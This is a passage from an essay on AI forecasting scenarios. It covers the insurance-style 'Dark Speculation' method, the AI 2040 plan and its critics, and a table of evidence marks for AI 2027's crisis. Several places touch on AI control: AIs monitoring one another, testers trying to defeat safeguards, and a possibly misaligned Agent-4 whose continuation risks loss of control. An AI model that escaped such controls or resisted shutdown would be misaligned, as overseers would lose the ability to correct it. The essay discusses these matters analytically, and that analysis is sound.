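In the comments, one reader doubted that countries under leaders such as Donald Trump follow their interests closely enough for the test to work. A reply from the AI Futures Project defended the test as a sanity check, saying that a plan may depend on a president acting irrationally, but whoever proposes it should explain why he would. Another reader pointed out that every scenario makes assumptions about who has the authority to make and enforce decisions, often without stating them.

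### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group of people write the story and another make the estimates. The proposal is based on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined terrorist attack. In one case, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

Their procedure has six steps:

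1. An agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe involving AI, including who does what and in which order.
2. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
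6. It writes a new story and repeats the process.

The expected yearly loss from one kind of catastrophe is λ × ξ, where λ is the average number of events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. For example, an event that happens once in 50 years and costs $50 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The agency adds up the expected losses for all the catastrophes it has considered.

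Analysts who don't write such stories may still notice some of the risks. If they notice this one with probability π, they underestimate the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. If π is 30%, the average underestimate is $700 million a year.

If the two jobs are separate, nobody has to estimate the probability of a story they spent months writing. But the underwriters still read the story, and Tversky and Kahneman found that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a more detailed outcome. To check for this, the agency could ask a second group to estimate the probability of the same outcome without reading the story. If the underwriters gave a higher estimate than the second group, at least one of the two estimates would be wrong.

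Carpenter and colleagues support the method with a mathematical model, not a trial. They assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, which would not happen if vivid stories consistently made underwriters overestimate the damage. They also assume that analysts who do not speculate cannot estimate imagined risks better than those who do. They acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on the estimated losses unless the catastrophe happens.

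The insurance exercise is only a partial precedent, because it mainly requires insurers to estimate losses. An insurer can look up which buildings it covers near a street corner in Atlanta, but estimating how often an unprecedented AI catastrophe will happen is much harder. Researchers could first try the method on smaller, more frequent events, such as AI agents breaking into company networks, so that they can check the estimates within a few years.

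### *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on *AI 2040*, which has six named authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes *AI 2040*'s central plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate the most advanced AI together, so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners on safety.

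In the story, AI becomes a major issue in a US presidential campaign, and the next president negotiates the deal with China. The two countries try to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power. China gets access to algorithms and time to catch up. China places data centres in Canada, and the United States places some in Mongolia, where they are deliberately vulnerable.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, development pauses in the mid-2030s with AI that outperforms top human experts. Independently trained AIs monitor one another, and teams of testers keep trying to defeat the safeguards. By 2032–33 the economy is growing by about 85% a year, and governments limit growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power. A citizens' dividend shares out the proceeds. People begin to trust the AIs in 2039 and hand them control in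 2040.

### Does calling it a recommendation change how to read it?

Timewell's *AI 2040 Forecast Explained* distinguishes the team's recommendation, which is to carry out the plan, from its predictions about the effects that follow. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the plan a wish list.

The label therefore changes how to read the decision to adopt the plan, but not how to read its consequences. A doctor's advice to stop smoking is good if stopping would help, even if the doctor expects the patient to carry on. Likewise, the deal's low chance of happening is not a reason to reject it. But claims that a certain kind of inspection would catch cheating, or that the economy would grow by 85% a year, are forecasts and need evidence.

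The distinction is hard to apply while reading. A consultant the project paid to criticise *AI 2040* called it an "optimistic forecast". He could not tell which events the authors wanted and which they included only to be realistic. For example, they might think handing control to AIs in 2040 is the best possible outcome, or only the best one they consider feasible.

The growth figures have drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) thinks the economic argument is weak even for readers who accept the technological one. He adapts the courtroom principle that jurors may ignore all the testimony of a witness who lies about one important fact. His version, "absurdum in uno, absurdum in omnibus", is that readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is.

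In one AI Futures Project model, the world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, or about 70% a year on average, which is far above other projections. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled three economic scenarios up to 2030 in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year, a rate at which an economy would grow about fourfold in a decade. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises the economist Charles Jones's case that AI's effect on growth will be modest for at least a decade, even if AI keeps improving very rapidly.

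Those economists are not modelling the world of *AI 2040*, where AI outperforms top experts and robots multiply, so the gap doesn't prove its growth figures wrong. Pethokoukis's rule is also too broad. A bad growth forecast would undermine the citizens' dividend, which depends on enormous wealth, but inspectors could still count chips if the economy grew slowly. A bad forecast would also weaken the political case for a pause, which is much easier to accept if people still become rich during it.

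Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a story meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs. In his view, giving Chinese companies time to catch up would make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved America's lead would look like containment to Beijing. Chinese leaders might understand the danger of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI that they control. Scenario scrutiny should catch this kind of incentive problem.

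*AI 2040* states how doubtful its authors are. Friedman reports that individual authors give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and that they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the first figure is the chance that governments adopt the plan, the chance that they adopt it and it still works properly ten years later is about 2–8%.

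An appendix describes ways the plan could fail. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* says that in these stories the monitoring works but people ignore its warnings, for example because regulators defer to the companies they oversee.

These odds are useful for deciding what to do if governments adopt only part of the plan. Research into verification would be worthwhile even if the treaty never happened. Deliberately vulnerable data centres could be dangerous without a lasting agreement, because a country might attack them first in a crisis. Friedman prefers to start with narrow obligations and limited inspections that countries can reverse.

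### Marking the evidence in a passage

The AI Futures Project suggests using footnotes and expandable boxes to show how confident authors are in each part of a scenario. Authors could also mark individual sentences with the kind of support each one has. The table does this for the crisis in *AI 2027*. Its text is reworded from the project's short retelling, with the vote from the race ending added, but the project did not supply the marks.

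| Sentence | Kind of claim | What the mark would tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| It is 2027, and AI progress has followed the scenario. | Trend | The date comes partly from extending a measured trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete. |
| OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to make its research 50 times as fast. | Model output | The number depends on uncertain estimates of how much AI labour helps when computing power is scarce. |
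| OpenBrain does not know whether Agent-4 is aligned. | Judgment | It follows from an argument about how training works, since nobody has observed such a system. |
| DeepCent is only two months behind. | Judgment | It depends on China's supply of chips and on the earlier theft of Agent-2. |
| If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control. | Judgment | The size of the risk depends on Agent-4's aims and on whether people could stop it. |
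| If OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up its lead. | Judgment | A two-month lead is worth much more if research is 50 times as fast. |
| The committee votes 6–4 to continue. | Illustration | The exact count is a plot detail, and the authors also wrote an ending with the opposite result. |

Only the first sentence rests fairly directly on measurements. The marks also show how doubt about one claim affects others. For example, a reader who thinks AI will make research three times as fast should worry less about losing the lead by shutting Agent-4 down. Changing the vote to 7–3, however, would not change the forecast.

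A mark such as "judgment" does not show how strong the judgment is, so the most important claims would still need probabilities. *AI 2027* already has much of the necessary information in its footnotes and supplements, and marking it in the main text would help readers who never open them.

### The cost to readers and writers

More scenarios and qualifications take longer to read. The AI Futures Project accepts that busy policymakers need a short list of main ideas, and CFG limited the number of its stories to avoid overwhelming people. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a commenter suspected that much of *AI 2040* was too "out there" to persuade politicians anyway. *AI 2027* reached millions of people with one main story and a late fork. Five equally developed stories might have reached far fewer, and people who stop reading don't benefit from careful qualifications.

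Some of these methods take much more work than others. A list of assumptions takes less than a page, and marks in the margin add almost no length, but a full set of scenarios takes a team and its reviewers months of work.

That work may explain why there are so few good alternatives to *AI 2027*. His team's contest drew about 15 entries, most of them poor, and Kokotajlo might take this as a sign that people who reject his forecast have no coherent alternative. But he is not a neutral judge of rival scenarios, and few people can spend months on a contest entry. People who expect slow progress may also have less reason to write about it, since a future without a crisis seems less urgent. A funder could test this by paying several teams of sceptics to spend a year on their own scenarios, with the same access to reviewers that *AI 2027* had.
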